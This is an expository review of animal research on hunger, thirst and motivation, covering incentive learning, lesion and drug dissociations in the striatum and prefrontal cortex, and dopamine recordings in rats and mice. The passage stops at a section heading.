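In Berridge's theory, which deals mainly with cues, the rat sees the salt lever and remembers the taste of salt, and its brain works out how attractive that taste is in the body's current state. This attraction attaches to the lever itself and makes the rat want to approach it. Berridge calls this "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from an ordinary desire that involves expecting to enjoy something. The rats' behaviour fits this description, since they nibble the metal lever even though that is not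 a sensible way to get salt. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues express the theory as an equation in which bodily state changes a cue's learned value.

Berridge's theory is compatible with Burton and Balleine's, but it doesn't explain why thirst didn't make the sucrose lever attractive straight away in the incentive learning experiments. The rats could see the lever before each drink, so it should have become a cue for the drink. Timing may be part of the answer. Robinson and Berridge's lever appeared for a few seconds and then the liquid came. In the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, the lever stayed in the box for half an hour and most presses produced nothing, so seeing it was little help in predicting when the next drink would come.

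Some evidence from drugs also suggests that the two routes are separate. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues found that blocking dopamine receptors stopped a cue from increasing either approach to food or lever pressing. They concluded that incentive learning depends on dopamine in a different way.

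### Pressing a lever for salt

An older finding seems to contradict the idea of separate routes. In 1968, Krieckhaus and Wolf reported that rats pressed a lever associated with salt more often when they were short of sodium, even though they had not yet tasted salt in that state. The pressing looks like a goal-directed action that responds immediately to a new need.

Dickinson and Nicholas tested this interpretation in 1983. They gave thirsty rats both salt water and plain water in the same box. Some rats had to press a lever for the salt water but got the plain water without pressing. For the others, it was the reverse. All the rats got each liquid equally often. The experimenters then made the rats salt-deprived and tested them with no liquid available.

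The rats whose presses had produced salt water pressed about as much as the others. If they had been pressing to get salt, they should have pressed more. Salt deprivation still increased pressing in both groups, but the increase depended on how often the rats had tasted salt water in that box during training, not on whether pressing had produced it.

The box had probably become a cue for salt, so being in it made the rats more active when they needed salt, and the lever was an obvious thing to act on. This supports the idea of separate routes, because the experimenters controlled what pressing produced and didn't have to infer it from the rats' behaviour. It also means an animal can work harder at an action that used to satisfy its current need without knowing that the action satisfies it.

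### How close the response is to the food

In Balleine's original experiments, rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food tray. A change in hunger affected the two responses differently. Rats that had trained while hungry and had never eaten the pellets when well fed kept pressing the lever after a large meal, but seldom opened the flap. Rats that had trained while well fed pressed slowly when they were hungry, but opened the flap often.

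This is a problem for the idea of separate routes, because opening the flap gets the rat food just as pressing the lever does. Opening the flap may, however, be mainly a Pavlovian response, in which the rat approaches a place where food appears. Researchers need to test this independently by showing that the response doesn't depend on what it produces, as Dickinson and Nicholas did for pressing a lever for salt. If they call a response Pavlovian because it changes immediately with hunger, no result could count against the theory.

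Another explanation is that the difference depends on how soon the outcome is expected. On this proposal, the brain makes two kinds of prediction. One is a general estimate of how well a plan will turn out, based on the results of similar plans. It can cover distant outcomes, but it reflects thirst only if the animal has learned how thirst affects the result. The other kind predicts particular bodily events, such as a salty taste or nausea. Inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem then determine whether the predicted event is good or bad for the body in its current state. These circuits don't need to learn that salt is good for an animal that lacks it. But they depend on receiving the prediction, which fades quickly if the event is some seconds or several steps away.

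This would explain why the salt rats responded straight away, since the salt had always come immediately after the lever. A rat that presses a lever for sucrose still has to walk to the tray, open the flap and drink, so the prediction of drinking is too weak to activate the inborn circuits when the rat considers pressing, but strong enough when it reaches the flap. In Dickinson and Nicholas's experiment, the rats tasted salt in the box but only some time after they pressed the lever, so the box would produce a stronger prediction of salt than pressing would.

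Dickinson has described a personal experience that fits this account. On holiday in Sicily, he ate some watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty, and the thought of watermelon was enough to make him go looking for more. He began to feel sick only when he got close to the stalls and saw the fruit, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth.

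In 1995, Balleine and colleagues found that incentive learning only slightly affected the response closest to the food and had a larger effect on the earlier one. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* used a similar arrangement with mice, which pressed one lever to gain access to another, then pressed that one for sucrose. General changes in need affect the first press in such a sequence less than the second.

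But these results don't show that the delay is responsible, because responses close to the food also occur near the sight and smell of the tray, which may act as Pavlovian cues. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could let rats press a lever that squirts liquid directly into their mouths. If only the delay matters, their pressing should respond to a new need almost immediately. If actions always depend on incentive learning, the rats should still have to taste the liquid in the new state before their pressing changes.

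A January 2026 revision of the proposal also makes the effect of distance less clear. After Dickinson had gagged on the watermelon, just thinking about eating more could presumably have made him feel sick, even with no watermelon nearby. So at least in people, some predictions of bodily events seem to reach further ahead than the original proposal allowed. According to the revision, the brain may have more than one system for predicting nausea, and one may learn from another.

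### Whether the salt rats had relevant experience

In 1996, Shipley and Colwill found no need for incentive learning when they switched rats from hunger to thirst. Their rats immediately favoured the action that had produced sucrose. Dickinson and Balleine noticed that Shipley and Colwill had used a weaker sucrose solution, and they got the same result when they tried a weak solution themselves. They suggested that weak sucrose tastes much like water, which the rats had drunk while thirsty all their lives. The rats could therefore apply what they knew about water to the sucrose, even though they had never drunk it while thirsty.

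Perhaps the salt rats did something similar. Ordinary feed contains some salt, and a laboratory rat may sometimes have been slightly short of it. The rat could then have learned that salty food tastes better when it lacks salt, and applied this to the lever the first time it badly needed salt.

This is possible but seems unlikely. Ordinary feed tastes very different from a solution three times as salty as seawater, which the rats had learned was disgusting. When Dickinson and Dawson's rats first became thirsty, they did not generalise from water to a stronger sucrose solution, which seems a smaller step. Experimenters could test the possibility by repeating the experiment with rats given more than enough sodium from birth. If those rats still approached the salt lever on its first appearance, earlier salt shortages could not be the reason.

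### Whether animals must experience an outcome before planning for it

A need can therefore immediately make a cue attractive, as it did with the salt lever, or change which outcome an animal plans to get. To change its plans, the animal usually has to know what the outcome is worth in that state. *On the origin of the reward function* describes the common assumption that evolution gives each species innate rewards, such as meat for a carnivore. Even if food and water are innate rewards, their value doesn't automatically guide a rat's plans whenever the rat needs them.

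A lack of information is a reasonable explanation of Dickinson and Dawson's result. A rat that has drunk sucrose solution only while hungry may not know that it relieves thirst, so it could want water and still not press for sucrose. This explanation works less well for Balleine's result. His rats had eaten the pellets many times and knew what they were. After a large meal they had no need for food, yet they kept pressing until they had eaten pellets in that state. If a rat's current needs directly determined how much it valued pellets, the rats should have pressed less straight away.

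The outcome hypothesis can accommodate this if animals store a separate value for each outcome in each bodily state. But a rat may be able to learn an outcome's value without *feeling* how good it is. Drinking while thirsty also provides a taste, wets the mouth and restores water to the body, and any of these might teach the rat what the drink is worth. Burton and Balleine think the emotional response is what matters, but the experimenters controlled only whether the rats consumed an outcome, so the tests can't separate that response from the other effects of drinking.

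If they are right, pleasure helps determine which goals an animal has, but incentive learning can't show whether pleasure is itself the goal. A rat that wanted sucrose and a rat that wanted the pleasure of drinking it would both ignore thirst at first, then favour the sucrose lever after drinking sucrose while thirsty.

It is harder to argue that the salt rats were pursuing a remembered pleasure, because they had never enjoyed the salt. They might still have been drawn by pleasure they felt when the lever appeared, since more than 80 per cent of them made "liking" movements in response to it before they got any salt. But these movements came near the end of each presentation, whereas the rats approached within seconds of the lever's first appearance. This suggests that the lever attracted them before they showed any sign of enjoying it, although they could have felt pleasure before it showed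 in their faces.

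## Lesions, inactivations and drugs that separate the two kinds of control

A behavioural test can show whether a rat presses a lever out of habit or to get a particular food, but not whether the two kinds of control depend on different parts of the brain. To find out, researchers damage or silence one small region and repeat the test. They have used the same method to ask whether enjoying a food and later working to get it depend on the same regions. If the regions differ, it is harder to argue that animals seek food for the pleasure it gives.

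### Double dissociations

If rats with damage to region A keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, region A may support goal-directed control. But using knowledge of an outcome may simply be harder than following a habit, so damage almost anywhere in the brain would disrupt that ability first. Researchers can rule this out if damage to another region, B, has the opposite effect, so that rats that would normally have formed a habit still adjust their pressing to how much they want the food. They call this pattern a *double dissociation*.

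Damage to B provides better evidence than damage to A, which might only have confused the rats. Confusion wouldn't explain why overtrained rats with damage to B pressed less specifically for the food they no longer wanted.

Experimenters can kill the cells in a brain region with a toxin, or silence them for a few hours with a drug such as muscimol. Because the silencing is temporary, a rat can learn while the region is working and take the test while it isn't, or the other way round.

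### The dorsal striatum

The striatum is a large structure deep in the brain that receives signals from much of the cortex and helps select actions. Its upper part, the dorsal striatum, has an outer (dorsolateral) and an inner (dorsomedial) region.

In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, which tend to produce habits. They then paired the sucrose with illness. In extinction, healthy rats kept pressing even though they had learned to avoid the sucrose, but rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less. Dorsomedial damage did not have this effect.

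Yin's group reported the other half of the dissociation in *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning* (2005). Their rats learned to press two levers for different outcomes. Rats with damage to the rear part of the dorsomedial striatum did not adjust their pressing after either outcome devaluation or contingency degradation. Damaging the region after training had the same effect, as did inactivating it with muscimol. So rats need the region both to learn about an action's outcome and to use that knowledge.

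*Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* describes a strong consensus that habits need the dorsolateral striatum and goal-directed actions need the dorsomedial striatum.

### The medial prefrontal cortex

Rats' prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, seems to have a similar division between the prelimbic cortex and the infralimbic cortex just below it. One experiment tested both regions after short and long training. The experimenters used a toxin to destroy the prelimbic cortex in some rats and the infralimbic cortex in others, and gave a third group the surgery without the toxin. Each rat then learned to press one lever for pellets and another for sucrose solution, in two different boxes. It earned about 500 rewards from one lever and only 50 from the other. Before each test, the rat had free access to one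 of the two rewards for an hour. It then had 15 minutes with each lever, during which pressing earned no rewards.

| Rats | Did devaluation reduce pressing after 50 rewards? | Did devaluation reduce pressing after 500 rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery only | Yes | No |
| Prelimbic damage | No | No |
| Infralimbic damage | Yes | Yes |

All three groups had learned at the same rate, so the damage had not simply made some rats more active than others. The infralimbic result comes from only seven rats, because the experimenters excluded four whose damage was in the wrong place or on only one side of the brain. The healthy rats' habit may have come from both the longer training and the reward schedule, since most of the longer training used an interval schedule while the shorter training used only ratio schedules.

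Damage before training might have stopped a habit from forming. Coutureau and Killcross (2003), in *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats*, avoided this problem by silencing the infralimbic cortex only after extended training. The rats' pressing became goal-directed again, so they must have kept their knowledge of the outcome throughout, as Bouton's experiments with different boxes also suggest.

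### Where the division blurs

Later experiments make it harder to treat the infralimbic cortex as a habit region. *Inactivation of prelimbic and infralimbic cortex* (2018) reports that silencing the infralimbic cortex can affect a well-practised response that is still goal-directed. In a University of Vermont dissertation, *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, rats learned a response that was goal-directed in one box and habitual in another. Silencing the infralimbic cortex turned the goal-directed response into a habit, the opposite of what Coutureau and Killcross had found. If both results are right, the region may help rats switch between the two kinds of control instead of producing habits itself.

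Rats may need the prelimbic cortex only while they learn what an action produces, not later when they use that knowledge. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009) found this in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, as have other researchers. Rats also don't need it for every kind of adjustment. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012) found that rats with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex still adjusted when the link between an action and its outcome changed. The prelimbic cortex is therefore unlikely to be where a rat stores the knowledge that a lever produces pellets.

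The damaged region could instead help the rat notice what matters. Sharpe and Killcross (2018) interpret the functions of the medial prefrontal cortex in terms of attention and action in *Modulation of Attention and Action in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*. A rat that paid little attention during training to the connection between a lever and its food would later fail a devaluation test, even if the damaged region had never represented the food.

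Damaging a brain region can show that an animal needs it for some behaviour, but not what the region represents. Damage can also make a region look unimportant if other regions compensate for its loss. In the prefrontal experiment, rats learned to press a lever at normal rates whichever region they had lost, presumably because either kind of control is enough for pressing a lever. Silencing a region for a few hours leaves less time for compensation than permanent damage does.

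The dorsolateral striatum also does more than maintain old habits. *Opposing roles for striatonigral and striatopallidal neurons in dorsolateral striatum* (2021) reports that two types of cell there have opposite effects on how the brain consolidates a newly learned action, long before overtraining could have made it a habit. *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (2007) found that rats needed the ventral striatum to learn an instrumental task, but needed the dorsal striatum only to perform it. If this is generally true, some effects of dorsal damage may come from trouble using knowledge the rat still has.

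*Acquisition of auditory discrimination mediated by different processes through two distinct circuits* (2025) divides the lateral striatum further, into two circuits that play different roles when rats learn which lever to press after a sound. If the sound changed after a correct choice and the rat switched levers, the experimenters treated the switch as a sign of stimulus-response learning. But a rat that knew the rule and wanted the reward would also switch, so the result doesn't show whether either circuit is specific to habit. It does suggest that the region called "dorsolateral striatum" is too broad to be assigned a single function.

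### Giving an outcome its current value

To act on a goal, a rat also has to know what the outcome is worth now. It seems to need the basolateral amygdala for this, which is part of a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is involved in emotion. Mannella and colleagues report that devaluation does not affect the choices of rats without a basolateral amygdala, and other researchers have found the same in monkeys.

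Coutureau, Marchand and Di Scala (2009), in *Goal-directed responding is sensitive to lesions to the prelimbic cortex*, found that damage to either the prelimbic cortex or the basolateral amygdala made rats insensitive to devaluation. They also disconnected the two regions by damaging one on the left side of the brain and the other on the right. This leaves each region working on one side, but the two can no longer easily communicate. These rats remained goal-directed, so both regions probably contribute to goal-directed control without depending on direct communication with each other.

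Theorists disagree about what happens to the value next. Mannella and colleagues propose that the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, combines value from the amygdala with the appeal of novelty, which they attribute to the hippocampus. This would put both on a common scale for choosing among possible goals in the prefrontal cortex. In a rival theory, the dorsomedial striatum selects goals and the accumbens mainly affects how vigorously the animal acts. Mannella and colleagues object that the rival theory does not explain why rats need the accumbens to choose between two levers after devaluation.

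The orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, also helps to keep values up to date. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* tested this with incentive learning. Mice learned to press for sucrose after two hours without food. The experimenters then made them hungrier by withholding food for 16 hours, and let them drink sucrose without pressing. The next day, in a test without sucrose, these mice pressed more than mice that had stayed on the two-hour schedule. As in the rat experiments, the mice pressed more only if they had tasted the sucrose while hungry, but they could taste it in an unfamiliar place.

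In other mice, the experimenters reduced activity in the orbitofrontal cortex only during the session when the mice drank without pressing. They did this with a drug that acts on receptors they had added to cells there. Hunger still made the mice lick more, but the next day they pressed no more than mice that had not become hungrier. Their pressing increased later, when it produced sucrose and the orbitofrontal cortex was working normally. The same treatment stopped mice from learning that sucrose was worth less when they became less hungry. The mice apparently detected the change in how good the sucrose was but did not store it in a form that affected their choices.

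A further experiment tested when the orbitofrontal cortex does this. In one mouse of each pair, light silenced the region for five seconds after the mouse's first lick of each serving. The other mouse got the same light at times unrelated to its own drinking. In six of eight pairs, the mouse with the randomly timed light reduced its pressing more after becoming less hungry. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the timing is uncertain.

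The insular cortex, which processes taste, may help a rat recall the learned value of a food. After a food is devalued, rats with damage to the taste area of the insular cortex have trouble choosing between actions when no food comes, but they adjust once they get the food again.

### Blocking opioids while rats drink

The mouse experiments hint that changing how good a food tastes isn't enough to change how much an animal seeks it. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2009) tested this directly in *Distinct opioid circuits determine the palatability and the desirability of rewarding events*, using naloxone, a drug that blocks receptors for opioids, morphine-like chemicals that the brain makes.

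The rats pressed a "seeking" lever to get access to a second lever, which delivered sucrose. They trained after two hours without food. Before a later session, some went 23 hours without food. Just before that session, the experimenters put either naloxone or an inactive liquid into one region of each rat's brain. All the rats then received 30 servings of sucrose over 40 minutes without having to press. The experimenters measured *palatability*, how good the sucrose seemed to taste, by how fast the rats licked. The next day, with no drug and no sucrose, they counted presses on the seeking lever.

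Without naloxone, hungrier rats licked faster and pressed more the next day. Naloxone could block either effect, depending on where it went:

| Naloxone in | Did hunger make rats lick faster? | Did hungry rats press more the next day? |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens shell | No | Yes |
| Ventral pallidum | No | Yes |
| Basolateral amygdala | Yes | No |

The accumbens shell is the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, and the ventral pallidum is a nearby region that receives many of its signals. Rats given naloxone in either region sought sucrose more after drinking it while hungry, although it had not become more palatable to them. Rats given naloxone in the basolateral amygdala found the sucrose more palatable but did not seek it more.

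The evidence about the accumbens and pallidum is weaker than the table suggests. It came from 16 rats for the accumbens and 18 for the pallidum, and in the pallidum the interaction between hunger and naloxone on licking was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). A second type of analysis favoured the conclusion that naloxone had prevented hunger from increasing palatability, but only by about two to one in the accumbens shell and three to one in the pallidum.

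Rats don't seem to need opioids in the amygdala to use a value they have already learned. In a further experiment by Wassum and colleagues, rats that had earlier drunk sucrose while hungry still pressed more in the unrewarded test when given naloxone just before it. The brain can therefore retrieve a value without repeating the opioid activity that helped to establish it. Wassum and colleagues see this as evidence against the neurologist Antonio Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis*, which holds that similar emotional processes are at work when an animal learns a value and when it later uses it.

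In a separate experiment with hungry rats, naloxone in the basolateral amygdala reduced seeking while pressing still produced sucrose. The reduction appeared only after about 12 minutes, when the rats had earned an average of 24 servings, and the drug had no effect before sucrose became available. Naloxone in the neighbouring central nucleus of the amygdala had no effect, which makes it unlikely that the drug worked by spreading to nearby tissue.

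### What this means for pleasure as the goal

If a rat seeks sucrose for the pleasure it remembers, blocking a rise in pleasure should also block the rise in seeking. The accumbens and pallidum results contradict this prediction, if licking speed measures pleasure. The amygdala result is easier to reconcile with pleasure as the goal. A rat might enjoy the sucrose more but fail to store a memory of the added pleasure, so it would have no reason to press more the next day.

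Other evidence separates pleasure from motivation. Smith, Berridge and Aldridge (2011), in *Disentangling pleasure from incentive salience and learning signals in brain reward circuitry*, found distinct signals for "liking" and "wanting" a sweet reward in the circuit between the accumbens and the ventral pallidum. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review, describes the circuits for the two as overlapping but distinct, so that motivation can increase without a matching increase in pleasure. However, "wanting" in this sense is mainly a response to cues, whereas Wassum and colleagues measured how much rats sought an outcome after learning its new value.

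The anatomical separation is also incomplete. Laurent, Leung and colleagues (2012), in *μ- and δ-Opioid-Related Processes in the Accumbens Core and Shell*, found that opioid receptors in the accumbens also influence choices, with effects that depend on the receptor type and the part of the accumbens. According to *The Role of Mu-Opioids for Reward and Threat Processing in Humans*, a 2021 review, stimulating opioid receptors in parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and insula increases rats' "liking" reactions. Yet reducing activity in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex left palatability largely unchanged, so a region may be able to increase pleasure without being necessary for it.

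A defender of pleasure as the goal could reply that licking is the wrong measure of pleasure. Naloxone prevented an increase in palatability, but it didn't make the sucrose taste bad, and the rats may have felt some other satisfaction from drinking while hungry. This is close to the view of Burton and Balleine, who define "liking" partly by its effect on an outcome's value as a goal. Berridge infers "liking" from facial reactions, so the two definitions can lead to different conclusions in an experiment like this one. But if any experience that raises an outcome's value counts as pleasure, no experiment could show a rat learning that value without pleasure. Testing whether pleasure is the goal therefore requires a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on what the rat later seeks.

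The opioid activity in the amygdala could also count as a reward signal, since it follows the outcome and changes what the rat will do later. It seems to train the value of a goal instead of strengthening a response to a cue, so the training and outcome hypotheses could both be true of the same lever press. But the rat might also be pursuing the signal itself. Both possibilities predict that a rat given naloxone will slow down only after several servings, either because it learns a lower value for sucrose or because it discovers that the signal no longer comes. To distinguish them, an experiment would have to produce the opioid activity without the sucrose, then test whether the rat would learn a new action to get that activity.

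## Recording and stimulating hunger and thirst circuits

Recordings can show more than lesions do about what brain regions represent while an animal decides, especially when experimenters can also switch on hunger or thirst artificially.

### Mice that are both hungry and thirsty

Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave mice that were both hungry and thirsty a free choice between food and water. They named the test after Buridan's ass, a philosophical puzzle about a donkey that stands midway between food and water with no reason to prefer either.

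The experimenters held each mouse's head still in front of two spouts, one for water and one for liquid food. One smell meant that both spouts were ready, and the mouse's first lick decided which drop it got. On a third of the trials, a different smell meant that it would get nothing. The experimenters salted the food so that it would relieve little thirst. Each session ran for hundreds of trials, until the mouse had had enough of both.

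In 22 sessions, 15 mice choosing between food and water took food many times in a row, switched suddenly to water, and later switched back. They did not satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, alternate by always taking what they needed more, or choose at random. When the two needs were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90 per cent of the time, and it generally did so more than 80 per cent of the time when the other need was greater. The lengths of these bouts fitted a constant 6 per cent chance of switching at each choice, which implies an average bout of about 16 choices. Mice that ran freely between two levers behaved similarly.

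Mice still chose water more often the greater their thirst was relative to their hunger, but a mouse's last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. Richman and colleagues estimated need from how much more food and water each mouse took before it stopped, rather than from measurements of its body.

### Brain activity before the choice

In seven mice, the experimenters recorded from hundreds of neurons at once. In the second before each smell, when the mouse couldn't know when the smell would come or which one it would be, about 20 per cent of the neurons fired at rates that helped predict whether the mouse would choose food or water. They were in many regions, including the hypothalamus (which monitors the body's needs), the midbrain, the striatum and the frontal cortex. Their combined activity predicted the next choice about equally well after trials with and without a reward,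 so it was not just an after-effect of the last reward. It became less predictive just before the mouse switched between food and water.

Richman and colleagues then used light to activate thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, a small region that detects when the blood is too concentrated. Ten seconds of light sometimes made hungry mice that were not thirsty switch from food to water. When they did switch, they often kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. In another test, the experimenters removed the spouts and smells before turning on the light. Brain activity still moved, on average, towards the pattern that normally came before water choices. Each of these tests used only two mice.

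To explain the bouts, Richman and colleagues compare the state of the brain to a ball on a landscape with a food basin and a water basin. Hunger deepens the food basin and thirst deepens the water basin. The ball's position, x, changes as follows:

dx = −a∇U(x) dt + b dW

Here U is the height of the landscape, dW is random noise, and a and b set how strongly the slope and the noise move the ball. The slope pulls the ball towards the bottom of its basin, while the noise occasionally pushes it over the ridge into the other basin. The mouse chooses food or water according to where the ball is when the smell arrives. As the mouse eats, the food basin gets shallower and the ball escapes it more easily.

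With three fitted parameters, the model reproduced the bouts and the inconsistent effect of the light. It also predicts that a mouse is more likely to switch after a longer wait, even if its needs haven't changed, because the ball has had more time to wander. The mice did switch more often after longer waits, but the match with the model was only moderate (R² = 0.41).

### A goal of food or water

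This activity has several features of a represented goal. It is present before the mouse can act, differs for food and water, lasts through trials without a reward, and predicts which outcome the mouse will choose. The mice often kept taking food after water had become the greater need. If they had only wanted as much reward as possible, they should have licked whichever spout offered more at that moment.

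However, Richman and colleagues looked for differences between the activity before food choices and before water choices, so their method can't detect a general goal of reward that is present before both. A mouse might also seek water for the pleasure or reward signal it brings, and be slow to switch between food and water.

The activity may represent a plan to lick in one direction rather than food or water, since food came from the right and water from the left. The effect of the light when there were no spouts makes this less likely, but thirst might have become a cue for licking left, which would be a habit. An experimenter could test this by devaluing the food while the mouse is away from the spouts. If the activity represents food as a goal, it should then appear less often even before the mouse tries the food spout again.

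### What dopamine neurons detect after a drink

Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, recorded dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain, while thirsty mice drank for five minutes. 22 per cent of the neurons became active as the mice licked, and 39 per cent became active about ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was gone.

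By then, water was reaching the blood. The later response also occurred when the experimenters pumped plain water straight into the mice's stomachs, but not when the mice drank salt water that dehydrated them, so it depended on rehydration rather than taste or licking. Other dopamine neurons responded to nutrients. When the experimenters pumped liquid food into the stomach, 10 per cent of neurons became active during the infusion and 13 per cent afterwards. How strongly a neuron responded to food did not predict how strongly it responded to water.

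Mice use the later response to learn which drinks relieve thirst. Grove and colleagues gave them two flavoured drinks. A pump put water into the mouse's stomach with each lick of one drink, and the same amount of salt water with each lick of the other. After three training sessions with each drink, the mice strongly preferred the flavour that had come with water, even with the pump off. In another version, the mice had only ten minutes with a drink, and the experimenters silenced the dopamine neurons after taking it away. These mice did not learn to prefer either flavour.

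The signal came many minutes after the mouse drank, so the brain must have kept some record of the flavour until then. If the signal had strengthened only what the mouse had just done, it would have strengthened whatever the mouse was doing when the signal came. The link with flavour seems important, because earlier attempts to train animals to work for fluid delivered only to the stomach had failed.

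The preprint *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors* (Grove, Hakimi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar learning about nutrients. Normal mice increased their preference for a flavour paired with sugar in the stomach from 35 to 81 per cent. When the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons throughout training, the preference hardly changed (48 to 53 per cent). The silencing didn't make mice eat less of foods whose calorie content they already knew.

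Nutrients in the gut released dopamine mainly in the front part of the basolateral amygdala, and more on the left side than the right. The experimenters used light to release dopamine there 20 seconds after mice licked a flavoured drink without calories, and the mice came to prefer that flavour. But the mice would not work for the light alone. This dopamine signal therefore seems to teach mice which flavours to want without being a goal itself. The simplest training hypothesis would predict that the signal strengthens every action that comes before it, but it doesn't. Releasing dopamine in the nucleus accumbens increased eating and drinking but did not teach a flavour preference.

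### Hunger and cues for food

Hunger and thirst also change how dopamine neurons respond before an animal eats or drinks. In the preprint *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues, 2025), 11 mice learned that one tone meant food was available and another meant water. To get either, they had to poke their noses into the right opening within five seconds. Hungry mice did this on 68 per cent of food trials and 29 per cent of water trials. Thirsty mice did it on 70 per cent of water trials and 28 per cent of food trials.

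Dopamine neurons also responded more to the cue for what the mouse needed. The table gives their peak responses in standard deviations:

| Mice | Food cue | Water cue |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Thirsty | 4.4 | 8.4 |

Most dopamine neurons responded to both the food cue and the water cue (72 per cent of those recorded in hungry mice and 62 per cent in thirsty mice). They therefore seem to distinguish food from water less when the cue appears than after the animal has eaten or drunk.

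Mamaligas and colleagues also created artificial hunger in mice that had eaten freely. They used a drug to activate *AgRP neurons*, cells in the hypothalamus that normally become active when an animal is short of food. In five mice, the share of food trials that succeeded rose from 22 to 65 per cent. The average peak response to the food cue rose from 2.4 to 6.1 standard deviations, while the response to the water cue did not change reliably. The food-cue response was about 1.5 or 1.7 times as large as in naturally hungry mice, depending on which of the preprint's two sets of figures is used.

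Filling up on a food has the opposite effect. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let rats fill up on either food or sucrose solution, then choose between the two. Dopamine release in the accumbens fell for whichever they had filled up on, and after a meal of food it also rose for sucrose. When the rats were hungry again, dopamine release returned to its earlier pattern.

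### Salt that becomes rewarding

A rat's need for sodium can change the direction of its dopamine response to salt, as well as the size. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, experimenters recorded dopamine neurons in six rats while the rats received either sucrose or strong salt solution after a tone. Salt pushed the neurons' activity below baseline when the rats had enough sodium, but raised it more than sucrose did when they were short of sodium.

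In *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine activity in the same mice when they were thirsty, then sodium-depleted, then thirsty again. In thirsty mice, water increased dopamine activity, while a strong salt solution increased it briefly and then lowered it below baseline. When the mice were sodium-depleted, salt increased activity and water reduced it. The original pattern returned when they were thirsty again. Dopamine activity rose and fell with licking, so it may partly reflect how eagerly the mice licked. Before the sodium-depletion test, the mice had also spent at least three days working for a salt solution while depleted, which gave them time to learn its new value.

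Rats don't seem to need that time. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) found that sodium depletion changed rats' dopamine response to salt itself, even if the rats had never experienced salt while depleted. But a cue for salt produced a dopamine response only after the rats had often experienced salt as pleasant.

This is surprising because Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever the first time they saw it while salt-deprived. Either the rats' approach didn't depend on this kind of dopamine response, or Robinson and Berridge's procedure produced the response sooner. Because the two experiments used different procedures, we can't tell which explanation is right by comparing them.

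*Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch* (Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) followed the change in the other direction, as sodium-depleted rats received salt solution in their mouths. Among the rats that reached satiation, the dopamine response dropped sharply just before they stopped reacting as if they wanted the salt. This happened only after they had received enough sodium to replace what rats typically lose during depletion.

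### Whether the reward signal selects the goal

All these recordings support the claim that need changes the size of the reward signal. The separate claim that need selects which outcome an animal seeks is supported by the animals' choices. Hunger might do both if it increases the dopamine response to a food cue and the larger response makes the mouse seek food. The artificial hunger experiment can't test this, because the drug changed both the dopamine response and the behaviour. The order of events in Bazzino and colleagues' experiment fits this idea, but a third process could have changed dopamine first and behaviour shortly afterwards.

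Studies of salt appetite suggest that animals can seek a specific thing they need without dopamine. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens did not reduce salt appetite. Earlier experiments that destroyed the ventral tegmental area, or dopamine terminals throughout the brain, also left salt appetite intact. Even with the whole accumbens silenced, sodium-depleted rats licked the salt solution more than 300 times in an hour, although they almost stopped drinking water. These rats can't have been drinking the salt solution to get dopamine activity in the accumbens, but they may have been drinking it for pleasure. Licking from a bottle is simpler than choosing a lever, so dopamine may still matter for choices that take more effort or planning.

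Recordings of individual neurons also suggest that the selection starts outside the dopamine neurons. If hunger simply made dopamine neurons more excitable, those that respond to both food and water cues should have responded more to water cues as well. They didn't, so Mamaligas and colleagues think hunger probably acts on signals about food before those signals reach the dopamine neurons.

Artificially inducing hunger or thirst can change what an animal seeks, but it can't replace the body's signals that the animal has eaten or drunk. When Grove and colleagues activated thirst neurons in mice that had drunk enough, the mice drank eagerly, but their dopamine neurons hardly responded until water arrived. The dopamine neurons then responded as strongly as if the mice had been dehydrated. Similarly, activating AgRP neurons increased the dopamine neurons' response to nutrients but had no effect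 on the dopamine neurons when nutrients were absent.

Turning thirst off artificially doesn't reproduce the effect of drinking. Ozawa and colleagues cite earlier work in which silencing thirst neurons in the subfornical organ did not activate dopamine neurons. An experimenter can make a mouse seek water by activating its thirst neurons, but would probably still have to get water into its body to teach it that a new drink is hydrating.

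## Recordings of dopamine as a teaching signal

Hunger and thirst change how strongly dopamine neurons respond to food and water. The response also depends on what the animal expected, which is the main reason neuroscientists think dopamine acts as a teaching signal.

### The original recordings

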